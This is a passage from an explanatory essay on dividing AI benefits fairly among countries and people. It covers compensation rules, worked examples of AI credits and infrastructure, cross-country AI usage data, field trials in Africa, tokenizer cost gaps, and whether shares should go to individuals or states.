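Economists have proposed several rules for dividing the good when the principles conflict. One is no-envy, which requires that nobody, given her own effort, would prefer another person's combination of units and background. The comparison has to include background because if people compared only units, the only division without envy would be equal shares, which compensate no one.

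Policy A is the only division that passes the no-envy test in the first example. No division passes in the second, because a badly placed person who makes little effort envies a well-placed hard worker unless she gets at least two more units than he does, but he envies her if she gets more than two thirds of a unit extra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* explains that no-envy combines both principles, so it fails when they conflict. Because the test doesn't always give an answer, economists have weakened it, for example by looking for the division in which the most envious person would need the least extra to stop being envious.

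Conditional equality sets a reference level of effort and equalises the outcomes people would have if they all made that effort. The neutral policy in the second example does this for an effort of 2, at which a badly placed person would get (4.5 × 2) + 1 = 10 and a well-placed person (3.5 × 2) + 3 = 10. The rule satisfies natural reward because people with the same background always receive the same amount. However, it does not fully compensate people whose effort differs from the reference. The amounts also depend on the reference chosen. Badly placed people would receive 5 units and well-placed people 3 at a reference effort of 1, compared with 4.33 and 3.67 at a reference effort of 3.

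Egalitarian equivalence uses a reference background instead. It makes each person as well off, at her own level of effort, as she would be if everyone had that background and the same number of units. The full-compensation policy in the second example does this, since everyone does as well as she would with 4 units and a background of 2, which is worth 6 to a person with low effort and 14 to a hard worker. Moulin's method of sharing the cost of a $12 million model applies the same idea, since each country did as well as if it had received seven free services.

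This rule compensates fully for background but does not guarantee equal amounts to people with equal backgrounds. The amounts again depend on the choice of reference. With a reference background of 1, both badly placed groups would get 4.67 units, but well-placed people would get 2.67 or 4 depending on their effort. Fleurbaey (2012), in *Three Solutions for the Compensation Problem*, describes conditional equality and egalitarian equivalence as dual, since each is strong where the other is weak.

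Egalitarian equivalence is also attractive for international schemes because it satisfies solidarity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Solidarity requires that a change in circumstances make everyone gain or everyone lose. If one country's harvests improved permanently, the donor would adjust the shares so that the other countries gained too.

Australia uses something close to conditional equality to divide revenue from its goods and services tax. According to the Commonwealth Grants Commission's *Approach to horizontal fiscal equalisation* (2025), each state should be able to provide services of the same standard "if each made the same effort" to raise its own revenue and was equally efficient. The commission works out what each state could have raised, so a state gets more money for having little to tax but not for choosing to tax lightly.

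The Western Australia Department of Treasury (2023) accepts that the aim of these principles may be clear but calls it extremely difficult to implement, because someone has to assess what counts as the same standard, effort and efficiency. Australia makes these assessments for a handful of states with one tax system and good statistics, while an international donor would have to make them for well over a hundred countries.

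### How the greatest total can penalise the worse-placed

All three rules try to help people who are badly placed. A donor that maximises total welfare may instead favour people who are better placed, as in Sen's example of the disabled person and the pleasure-wizard. The table applies the same formulas, √*x* for the first recipient and 2√*x* for the second, to 10 units and adds equal shares for comparison.

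| Division | First recipient's outcome | Second recipient's outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 (greatest total) | 1.41 | 5.66 | 7.07 |
| 5 and 5 (equal shares) | 2.24 | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 8 and 2 (equal outcomes) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

The greatest total is only about 5% higher than the total with equal shares, but it leaves the first recipient's outcome 37% lower.

In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen (1974) proposes a rule against this, the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, the best division must not give the first person less income than the second. In this example the first recipient must get at least 5 units, so the axiom rules out the division with the greatest total and permits the other two. An earlier version from 1973 required her to get more than the second recipient, which would also rule out equal shares.

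The axiom is easier for donors to apply than a rule that maximises total welfare. A donor only has to know which recipient would be worse off if both received the same amount, rather than compare how much each would gain from another unit. Most people could say whether Chad or Denmark would be worse off with the same number of AI credits per head, but hardly anyone could say how much an extra thousand credits would add to welfare in each.

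The axiom can still be too strict, because it protects a person's share even if she can do almost nothing with it. In the 1979 lecture, Sen conceded that the stricter version was "unnecessarily demanding" as an argument against utilitarianism. Giving some weight to disadvantage, as well as to the size of the gain, is enough to reject the greatest total as the only standard.

Recipients may also disagree about who is badly placed. Fleurbaey and Maniquet discuss a version of the axiom that applies only if everybody agrees that one person's endowment is worse than another's. It would protect someone who is blind and otherwise like her neighbour, but would not rank a perfect memory against perfect teeth. This avoids part of Pogge's objection to ranking people by their natural gifts, but leaves many cases undecided.

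### AI credits for two countries

Suppose a donor has AI credits to share between two countries with equal populations, an average of 4 credits per head. Let *x* be the credits a country gets per head and *y* the value of its existing infrastructure, such as power lines, data centres and internet connections. What the donor can achieve depends on how credits and infrastructure combine.

If a country's outcome is the sum of its credits and its infrastructure, credits can make up for a lack of infrastructure. With infrastructure worth 1 in one country and 3 in the other, credits of 5 and 3 bring both to 6. But if infrastructure is worth 1 and 11, no division of the 8 credits can equalise them, because the first country reaches only 9 even if it gets them all. In such cases, under the rules that Fleurbaey and Maniquet survey, the better-placed country gets nothing and the other gets all the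 credits. To close the gap, the donor would need an average of 5 credits per country instead of 4.

It is politically hard to keep giving a country nothing, especially if it helps to pay for the scheme. Australia now guarantees every state a minimum share per head. The Commonwealth Grants Commission (2026) reports that this share may not fall below 75% of the average, or below the share of New South Wales or Victoria, whichever is lower. It estimates that the law behind these changes will cost the national government A$6.6 billion in 2026–27, mostly in payments to ensure that no state is worse off than before. Under a 75% floor, the country with infrastructure worth 11 would get 3 credits per head and the other would get 5. Their outcomes would be 14 and 6, a gap of 8, compared with 2 without the floor. A donor might accept this to keep a rich contributor in the scheme, but much of the burden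 would fall on the poorer country.

If outcome = *x* × *y*, credits and infrastructure are useful only together. With infrastructure worth 1 in the first country and 3 in the second, the donor can still equalise their outcomes at 6 by giving 6 credits to the first and 2 to the second. To maximise the total outcome, the donor would give all 8 credits to the second country, which would then reach 24 while the first stayed at 0.

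If the first country has no infrastructure at all, its outcome is zero however many credits the donor sends. The only way to make the two countries equal is to give the second country no credits either, so that both get nothing from the scheme. Giving priority to the worst off does not help the first country either, because credits cannot raise its outcome.

This case also shows why the Weak Equity Axiom can be too strict. Suppose infrastructure in the first country is worth 0.01 instead of zero. The axiom would still give that country at least 4 credits per head. With 4 credits, its outcome would rise to 0.04, while the second country's would fall from 24 to 12. Fairness hardly seems to require this, particularly if the donor could help the first country in some other way.

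The better response is to supply the missing input. Suppose the donor can spend its budget on credits or infrastructure, and a unit of each costs the same. If a country with no infrastructure gets 8 credits, its outcome is zero, but if it gets 4 credits and 4 units of infrastructure, its outcome is 16. The infrastructure has to come first, since the country could not use the credits while it was still building.

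Which formula is more realistic depends on what is missing. An AI service can partly replace a specialist, so a clinic without one may gain more from the service than a clinic that already has several. But a clinic without electricity gains nothing from it. If a donor combines staff and electricity in one index and assumes that credits can make up for a lack of either, it will send credits to places that cannot use them.

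Unlike a missing coastline, missing infrastructure can also be built with money and time, so the lack is fixed only for a donor that can give nothing but credits. An AI company offering free use of its model may be in that position. A development bank can also fund infrastructure, so it should ask whether credits are the right thing to send before it works out how to divide them.

### Separating bad luck from bad policy

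All of these calculations assume that the donor knows *y* and *z*. For countries, *y* is roughly what a government inherited and *z* is what it has done since. A United Nations panel tried to separate the two when it built an index of countries' vulnerability to shocks such as storms and falling export prices. According to *High level panel on the development of a Multidimensional Vulnerability Index* (2024), the index must distinguish inherited problems from those caused by policy, so that a country's score does not depend on its government's will.

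The panel developed the index because countries usually qualify for cheap loans by having a low national income per head, which the panel considers a weak measure of development. It shows what a country earned in one year but not how easily a storm could wipe that out. The new scores are uncorrelated with income, so the index gives donors information they did not have before. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's report in August 2024. The United Nations' *Draft Final Assessment Report* (2025) notes that the Assembly also invited governments and lenders to consider how vulnerability could affect access to cheap loans.

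Luck and policy are still hard to separate, because the index counts a lack of resilience, and resilience depends largely on infrastructure and education, which past governments could have improved. SDG Action's *Assessing vulnerability to prevent crises* criticises how the index handles resilience and points to odd results, such as Nepal ranking as less vulnerable than India. A party that has governed for thirty years can hardly blame a poor road network on bad luck, though a minister who took office last year might. The country's children did not choose the roads in either case, so a donor who cannot tell luck from policy has a reason to lean towards compensating.

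Effort is even harder to observe, and this favours conditional equality. Under full compensation in the second example, badly placed people got 5 units if their effort was low and 4.33 if it was high. If the donor cannot check, all of them have a reason to claim low effort, and only giving them equal amounts removes that reason.

Valletta (2007), in *A Fair Solution to the Compensation Problem*, studies this difficulty for a planner who wants to compensate people for lacking a talent but has limited information. The best policy pays only people whose talent is below a certain level, and pays the same amount to everyone with the same talent. Valletta compares this with disability benefits in Italy, where doctors assess the percentage by which a person's ability to work is reduced. People assessed at under 33% got nothing, while those assessed at 74% or more got a monthly payment if they earned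 little enough.

Valletta's result gives some support for excluding people with mild disabilities, but not for sudden jumps in payment. Someone assessed at 73% got no monthly payment, while someone one point higher might. A donor of AI credits could similarly exclude countries with good infrastructure and give the rest gradually more credits the worse their infrastructure is. The UN panel's findings also support a gradual scale, since most countries' scores lie close to the middle and the panel thought it difficult to set a cut-off.

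### The incentive to look worse off

A donor that compensates for poor infrastructure rewards countries for having poor infrastructure, or for appearing to. In the earlier example, two countries have infrastructure worth 1 and 3, and outcome = *x* + *y*. If the second country reports 1 instead of 3, the donor will give each country 4 credits. The honest country will end at 5 and the other at 7. If the report had been accurate, both would have reached 6.

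There is some evidence that governments adjust their income figures to stay eligible for aid. In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) examined reported national income per head around the limit for loans from the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries. They found patterns consistent with such adjustment in early figures, but only among countries that depended on aid. The result was somewhat sensitive to leaving out individual countries, and the pattern was absent from later, revised figures. This evidence does not prove cheating, but it gives donors a reason to wait for revised data when they can.

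A country can also stay badly off without lying. Suppose the first country builds infrastructure worth one more unit, which raises it from 1 to 2. The donor then equalises again, cutting that country's credits from 5 to 4.5 and raising the other's from 3 to 3.5. Both end at 6.5, so the first country gains only half the value of what it built. In a scheme that equalised a hundred countries of the same size, it would gain one hundredth. Few finance ministers would pay for a power station on those terms, although voters who want electricity for other reasons may still insist on one.

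Donors can reduce the problem by closing only part of the gap between countries. This lets each country keep more of what it builds but leaves the worst-placed further behind. Donors can also rely on facts that a government cannot easily change, such as distance from the sea, or measure internet speeds themselves instead of asking ministries. Under a related principle in the Australian system, which the Western Australia Department of Treasury lists as policy neutrality, a state should not be able to raise its grant by changing its own policies.

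Another option is to base each country's credits on the infrastructure it had on a past date. The first country would then keep its 5 credits after building, reach 7 and get the full benefit of its work. No government could gain by neglecting its power grid from then on. However, the figures would become less accurate every year, and a country that lost its grid to a cyclone after the chosen date would need an exception.

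## Does the same access bring people the same benefit?

Any formula for dividing AI credits depends on how much recipients gain from each credit. Kofi and Amina, the two market traders with the same subscription, were invented, but since 2023 researchers have run trials in which people given the same AI tool gained very unequally from it. Usage figures from AI companies and the World Bank also show large differences between countries, but these are harder to interpret because they record how many people use AI rather than what it does for them.

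### How much each country uses AI

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymous data sent by its products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. The share was 28.8% in the global North, broadly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the global South. The previous quarter's shares were 27.5% and 15.4%, according to JC's *Revolução da IA acelera em ritmo desigual* (2026). The gap therefore grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although the South's share grew slightly faster in relative terms, by about 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North.

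A country does not need to develop AI to use it heavily. In the first quarter of 2026, the United Arab Emirates ranked first in AI use, with 70.1%, and the United States ranked 21st, with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), in April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Everyone in these figures was already online, so a lack of internet access cannot explain the whole gap. But some may have had only a slow connection on a shared phone, and the figures leave out other chatbots.

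Anthropic publishes an index of how much each country uses its Claude models. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports June 2026 scores of 6.40 for Australia, 0.96 for Brazil and 0.14 for Haiti. Australia therefore uses Claude about 46 times as much per working-age person as Haiti.

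Income accounts for part of the difference in use. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that a country with 1% higher GDP per person tends to have 0.7% higher use of Claude per person. If that held at all income levels, a country ten times as rich would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalyses the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and argues that income does not explain use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

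National averages also don't show how unevenly people use a technology within a country. India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for over half of the country's use, and 45.2% of the tasks belong to software-related occupations. A donor that gave every Indian the same credits would mostly help programmers, at least at first.

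Low use is weak evidence of low benefit. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework's share of Claude use is highest in the poorest countries, and an hour of tutoring may help a student there more than an hour of comparing products helps a shopper in Sydney. To find out who benefits, researchers have to give people access and measure what changes.

### Trials in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Kenya of an AI adviser for small businesses, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023). The researchers randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to receive either access to the adviser through WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no clear difference to the average business. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the adviser,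 while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

Suppose one shop makes $200 a month and another makes $50, and these percentages apply to their profits. If both use the adviser, the first makes $230 and the second $46, so the same access widens the gap from $150 to $184. This is worse than anything in the compensation formulas, where an extra credit might not help a badly placed recipient but never harmed her.

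The World Bank attributes the difference to the stronger owners' skill in choosing and applying the advice. If an owner wants more customers, a chatbot might suggest cutting prices, buying advertisements and stocking new goods. All three are sensible in general, but a shop with thin margins could lose money on any of them. A current model would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but the owner would still have to decide what to do, unless the model took over some of the work, such as keeping the accounts.

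*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports on a World Bank trial in Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students practised English after school for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4, while teachers guided the sessions. They scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students outside the programme, enough to lift a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. On the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, the gain was 0.31 standard deviations.

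Students at every starting level benefited, but girls gained more than boys, and students with better earlier results gained more than weaker ones. The trial's comparison group had no extra lessons, so the gains may have come from the chatbot, the additional hours of supervised study, or both.

The World Bank also describes Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per student.

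Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on AI Consult, a tool that used the model GPT-4o. It ran in the background while clinicians typed their notes and interrupted them only when it detected a possible serious error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

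These clinicians also set off fewer serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests they were learning from the tool. At first, clinicians did not respond to the warnings on their own, so Penda had to coach them and track their responses. The study shows that clinicians made better decisions, but it found no statistically significant difference in how many patients recovered.

### Where the least skilled gained most

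In several well-known studies, unlike in the Kenyan business trial, less skilled workers benefited more than highly skilled ones. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their company introduced an AI assistant that used an early GPT model to suggest replies during live chats. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents worked only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

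Noy and Zhang (2023) found a similar pattern in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let half of them use the original 2022 version of ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher. The weakest writers improved most, so the gap between stronger and weaker writers shrank.

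The World Bank cites evidence of the same levelling up in software development. It considers this promising for developing countries, because a nurse with an AI tool might do screening that would otherwise have to wait for a scarce specialist. In Bangladesh, AI imaging let clinics screen nearly 40% more patients a day for eye damage caused by diabetes.

### Why the results differ

Who benefits seems to depend mostly on the task. The support assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, so it could supply the judgment that weaker agents lacked when resolving a customer's problem. A new agent could copy a good reply without knowing why it was good, and if it failed she found out within minutes. A Kenyan shopkeeper using the business adviser needed that judgment herself. She had to think of the right question, judge several answers, spend her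 own money on one of them and wait months to see whether it worked.

The clinic study fits this explanation because AI Consult warned clinicians who missed a symptom, even if they had not realised they needed help. The Nigerian trial falls in between, because teachers told students what to practise but each student had to make sense of the chatbot's replies.

Training can also reduce how much users have to work out for themselves. In Sierra Leone, teachers were more likely to use AI tools if someone had shown them how to fit the tools into their work, even when the tool was on WhatsApp, which they already knew. The World Bank also cites a study of more than 500 start-ups around the world, in which entrepreneurs who learned how other companies had used AI found more uses for it in their own. Firms in developing countries give lack of knowledge and cost as their two main reasons for not using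 AI.

A tool that suits local conditions poorly can work worse for everyone there, skilled or not. In Nigeria, a system that had learned medical norms from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, because the patients there were so different. A tool for screening diabetics' eyes rejected more than 20% of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics did not match that in its training images.

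Connectivity explains little of the contrast between the trials, because everyone in them had a working phone or computer. It has more to do with who can take part at all. The same is true of basic education. Even the weakest writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment were college graduates, and even the worst support agents had been good enough to hire. Equal gains within such groups are weak evidence of how much a farmer who cannot read would benefit.

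This explanation of the differences is likely but not certain, because the studies used different models in different countries and measured outcomes as different as profits and chats per hour. A better test would give the same shopkeepers either an open-ended adviser or a tool for one narrow job, such as deciding when to reorder stock, and see whether the weaker shopkeepers did better with the narrow tool.

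### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Language affects the price of AI as well as its quality, since some languages need more tokens than others for the same sentence.

Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Engineers build the tokenizer by running an algorithm over a large sample of writing. The algorithm starts with a list of single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the pair that most often occurs side by side. It adds that pair to the list as a new token and repeats the process until the list reaches a set length, often 100,000 tokens or more.

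If most of the sample is English, a common word such as "customer" becomes one token, while a word of the same length in a language that rarely appears in the sample stays in several pieces. The script also matters, since computers usually store an English letter in one byte and a Gujarati or Telugu letter in three.

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages under its old and new tokenizers. The table covers four of these languages and shows how many such greetings a million tokens would cover.

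| Language | Tokens, old tokenizer | Tokens, new tokenizer | Greetings per million tokens, old | Greetings per million tokens, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 37,000 | 41,700 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 11,100 | 32,300 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 6,900 | 30,300 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 6,300 | 22,200 |

With the old tokenizer, an equal token allowance gave a Telugu speaker about a sixth of what it gave an English speaker. With the new one, it gives her a little over half. To make up the difference, a donor could give her about 1.9 million tokens for every million it gives the English speaker, or measure the allowance in questions answered instead of tokens.

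One greeting is a small sample, and OpenAI's list includes no African language. Amina's language, Dagbani, has far less text online than Telugu and may well fare worse. But the table also shows how quickly a conversion factor can change. OpenAI cut the cost of writing in Gujarati by more than three quarters by rebuilding one piece of software, without donor funding.

Amina still needs a model that works in Dagbani more than she needs a larger allowance, because extra tokens do not make the answers any better. In *The Token Tax* (2025), Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on questions in 16 African languages and found them less accurate in languages that needed more tokens per word. Models that reason in steps did better and narrowed the gap. In Japan, AI tools' accuracy on local professional exams rose from around 50% with earlier models to more than 90% with recent ones, and JC reports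 that this helped spread their use in universities and companies.

### What the World Bank would spend on first

The World Bank says a country can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, or advance the technology by building frontier systems. It advises most developing countries against building frontier systems, at least for now. The largest American AI companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which is more than the annual GDP of many countries.

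It recommends that governments pay first for what it calls analog foundations, meaning reliable electricity, internet access and basic education. In sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32% of rural schools had no regular electricity, 68% had no consistent internet connection, and 89% of ten-year-olds could not read and understand a simple text. Private companies are unlikely to fix these problems in remote areas. Governments should then help local developers adapt AI by expanding access to computing power, collecting data in local languages and training technical staff. The report also suggests lower taxes on cheap smartphones, and directories where businesses can look up AI tools and what they do.

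This order does not require people without electricity or schooling to wait for AI. The World Bank also favours "small AI", its term for AI suited to the conditions people already live in. Such a tool might run offline on a phone, or answer a voice call from someone who cannot read. Rori shows that a tutor can work without smartphones or fast internet, so in some places redesigning the tool may be quicker than improving local conditions. But children still have to be able to read to use a text-message tutor.

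There is little evidence that these tools work. World Bank researchers reviewed 9,762 studies of AI in digital health. Only 57 had tested tools for frontline health workers with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and 17 of those provided causal evidence of an effect on health, quality of care or efficiency. The report acknowledges that it is hard to find definitive evidence that AI is speeding up growth, creating better jobs or improving public services at scale.

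Its survey of firms also has gaps, because it covers only formal firms with at least five employees. About a fifth of small firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand use AI chatbots, compared with a quarter in the United States, a difference that looks modest. But more than half of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries work for themselves, so the survey misses most of the people a sharing scheme would be meant to reach.

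The advice to put electricity and schools first is based mainly on history rather than on trials of AI. Countries that lacked the infrastructure, skills and institutions for earlier technologies gained less from them, and the World Bank expects the same with AI. This seems a sound basis for the advice, partly because electricity and literacy are worth having even if AI proves less useful than hoped. The history is less helpful for dividing a fixed budget. A minister with $10 million could not use it to decide whether to connect fifty more schools to the grid or to put an AI tutor in the schools that already have power.

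### Which conversion factors a donor can change

Many of the conditions that decide what people gain from AI respond to some other good, though not equally fast.

| Conversion factor | What could change it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| No device or connection | Phones, cheaper data, or a tool that works by text or voice | Months |
| No reliable electricity | Grid connections or solar panels | Months to years |
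| Not knowing how to use the tool | Training, and a supervisor who follows up | Weeks to months |
| A tool that fits local conditions badly | Local data, testing and adaptation | Months to years |
| More tokens for the same sentence | A larger allowance now, a better tokenizer later | At once, or with the next model |
| Poor reading | Schooling, with voice tools in the meantime | Years |

When an obstacle keeps people from benefiting from AI, a donor should compare the cost of removing it with the cost of sending more AI. Repairing existing software can be worth as much as providing new hardware. In Mali, making a mobile app for community health workers more reliable more than doubled the chance that they completed the minimum number of home visits.

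A donor cannot change other factors within the life of an ordinary scheme. A fifty-year-old trader can learn more, but her first language and early schooling are fixed. A country's mix of jobs also changes slowly. The World Bank estimates that AI could complement about 16% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and automate another 4.5%, which leaves nearly four fifths that current systems hardly affect. It expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. About two thirds of that difference comes from wider adoption in advanced economies, and cheaper access and training could help narrow the gap in adoption. Much of the rest presumably reflects differences in the work people do, such as growing cassava or selling insurance, which more credits would not change.

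Factors like these can only guide the allocation, and the right response to them is not always a larger share of the same good. If a language needs twice as many tokens for the same text, doubling its speakers' allowance corrects the difference exactly. But in a farming country, money for weather forecasts may do more good than chatbot subscriptions. When farmers in the Indian state of Telangana got AI forecasts, some raised their spending on the farm by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560.

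The donor also has to be able to observe the factor. An AI system that used mobile phone records to identify poor households in Bangladesh was less accurate than traditional methods. Language and access to electricity are easier to check, and people have little reason to misreport them.

The struggling Kenyan shopkeepers are the hardest case. Their sales show their need, so a donor that gives priority to the worst off would offer them the adviser first, even though it seems to have hurt their businesses. Skill in running a business can improve with practice and teaching, but a subscription alone did not give these owners that skill. Until a trial shows that a newer system helps such owners, cash or some hours with a human mentor would be a safer gift.

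## Should the shares go to people or to states?

The Kenyan trial gave its AI adviser to individual shop owners, but most international schemes deal with governments. The choice between individuals and governments involves two questions that people often confuse: whose claims count when a scheme works out the shares, and who should receive the good. A vaccine fund might work out each country's share by counting children, because the claims are theirs, but ship the doses to the health ministry to hold on their behalf, because the ministry has the refrigerators.

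The reverse can also happen. Suppose a foreign company ruins a country's fisheries and the government wins compensation for the whole nation. The government could ask the company to pay it straight into citizens' bank accounts. So even if only people have claims, donors may have good reason to pay governments.

### Whose claims count?

Cosmopolitans hold that claims belong to individual people, and that each person's claim counts equally for everyone, not just for her fellow citizens. Pogge, who set out these conditions, accepts that nations matter, but only because they matter to the people in them. Beitz reached a similar view by extending Rawls's argument that fellow citizens owe one another a fair division of what they produce together. He argued that, through trade, people in different countries now produce a great deal together too. Caney argues, without relying on trade, that if it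 is unfair for a child's race or class to limit her prospects, it is also unfair for her nationality to limit them.

Rawls himself did not extend his theory this way. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines two societies that start with the same wealth and population. One saves and industrialises, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first society to pay the second. He accepts a duty to help societies that cannot yet run decent institutions, but only until they can. Cosmopolitans reply that a child born in the poorer society did not choose how much that society saved.

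Thomas Nagel gives a reason why the strongest duties might apply only within a state. A state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. No world government imposes laws on everyone in this way. Beyond the state, Nagel recognises a minimal duty, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, to people facing starvation or "early death from easily preventable disease". Miller also defends a global minimum, but thinks that self-governing nations should otherwise live with the results of their own decisions.

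Pluralists hold that different relationships create different duties. Risse holds that people owe more to members of their own state than to people with whom they only trade under shared rules, but that they still owe those trading partners more than charity. Cohen and Sabel argue against Nagel that an international body whose rules have large effects on people must take those people's interests into account, even though it is not a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about the rules of the world economy relies on a similar idea.

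Suppose the United States raises $100 billion from a tax on AI companies. On Nagel's view, Congress could spend nearly all of it on Americans once the country had done its part to relieve severe poverty abroad. Caney would see no reason to favour an American over a poorer Ghanaian. A pluralist would say that what the United States owes Ghana also depends on what it does to Ghana. If it decides which countries may buy advanced chips, it is making rules for their people and owes them some consideration in return. Pluralism seems the most convincing position for AI, since a few governments already control what people elsewhere can buy. But it is vague, because considering Ghanaians' interests could mean anything from giving Ghana a seat at a meeting to giving it a billion dollars.

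These philosophers disagree mostly about how much people in different countries owe one another. Beitz and Miller could both support a grant to Ghana's health ministry.

### Goods that only a group can use

Cash, phones, training and AI subscriptions can go to individuals, but a power supply or a data centre can't be divided among them, because no one can use a small fraction of it. Suppose a power station costs $500 million and would serve 10 million people. A donor could give each person $50 instead, but they would be unlikely to pool the money, since each would gain by keeping their share and letting the others pay. Somebody therefore has to act for the group, usually a government or a public utility.

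The group can be smaller than a country. A model that works properly in Dagbani would help Amina and other speakers of the language, who are a minority in Ghana. A university in northern Ghana might be a better recipient for that grant than a ministry in Accra.

Groups also have bargaining power that individuals lack. One subscriber cannot persuade an AI company to support her language or give notice before it ends a service, but a government that buys for 50 million people might. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand both access to frontier systems and help with building its own. If a donor bought subscriptions for individual Indians, they would get the service but none of this leverage. A small country has little leverage on its own, so it would probably have to negotiate as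 part of a regional bloc.

### Self-determination as a separate aim

Two countries could have equally healthy people and equally good AI in their clinics but differ in who controls the AI. In one, parliament chose the model, and the health ministry can replace it or change the advice it gives about childbirth. In the other, a foreign company makes those decisions. Anyone who thinks the second country is missing something, even if the company never withdraws the service, values self-determination for its own sake.

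Dennis and colleagues list this aim separately from economic growth. They cite the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which affirms a right to self-determination, as a precedent that UN initiatives might follow. Cosmopolitans can accept the aim too, because control over one's environment is on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, and a citizen may have good reason to want a say in how her country's clinics work.

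Supporting self-determination can conflict with growth. Suppose a country could build a translation service for $20 million or rent a slightly better foreign one for $5 million. A donor that cared only about growth would pay for the rental, while one that valued self-determination would offer the country $20 million and let it decide whether control of the service was worth the extra $15 million.

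Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing can leave recipients dependent, and they want recipients to gain more influence over AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines redistributing economic gains with technology transfer and training. It also aims to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities, which limits self-determination because the countries that hold the technology would probably decide what counts as dangerous.

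A government can also have control that its people lack. A regime that makes a model hide news of a massacre may call this self-determination, but its citizens have lost control. Some peoples have no state to represent them. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea says that deep-sea mining should take particular account of peoples without self-government, but only parties to the convention can join the International Seabed Authority, which manages the mining. The Authority's *ISA Technical Study 31* finds no provision for dependent territories or Indigenous peoples to take part, and expresses doubt that the Authority could ensure the money reached them.

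### Dividing $100 million among three states

Suppose a fund has $100 million for three states, with 1 million, 9 million and 90 million people. The table shows what each state gets under four rules, with the amount per person in brackets.

| Rule | 1 million people | 9 million people | 90 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | $33.3 million ($33.33) | $33.3 million ($3.70) | $33.3 million ($0.37) |
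| Equal shares per person | $1 million ($1) | $9 million ($1) | $90 million ($1) |
| People in the middle state count three times | $0.8 million ($0.85) | $22.9 million ($2.54) | $76.3 million ($0.85) |
| $5 million per state, the rest per person | $5.9 million ($5.85) | $12.7 million ($1.41) | $81.5 million ($0.91) |

Equal shares per state give someone in the smallest state 90 times as much as someone in the largest. They also give states a reason to split. If the largest state split into ten, there would be twelve states with $8.3 million each, and its 90 million people would together get $83 million instead of $33 million, though the new borders would not seem to make them more deserving.

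The third rule gives extra weight to the middle state because its people are poor. It counts the state's 9 million people as 27 million, which brings the total to 118 million. Each unit of weight is then worth about 85 cents, and each person in the middle state gets three times that. Because the rule uses average national income, a rich family in the middle state gets triple weight even though a poor family in the largest state does not. A cosmopolitan would prefer to weight each person by her own income, but few countries have the records for that.

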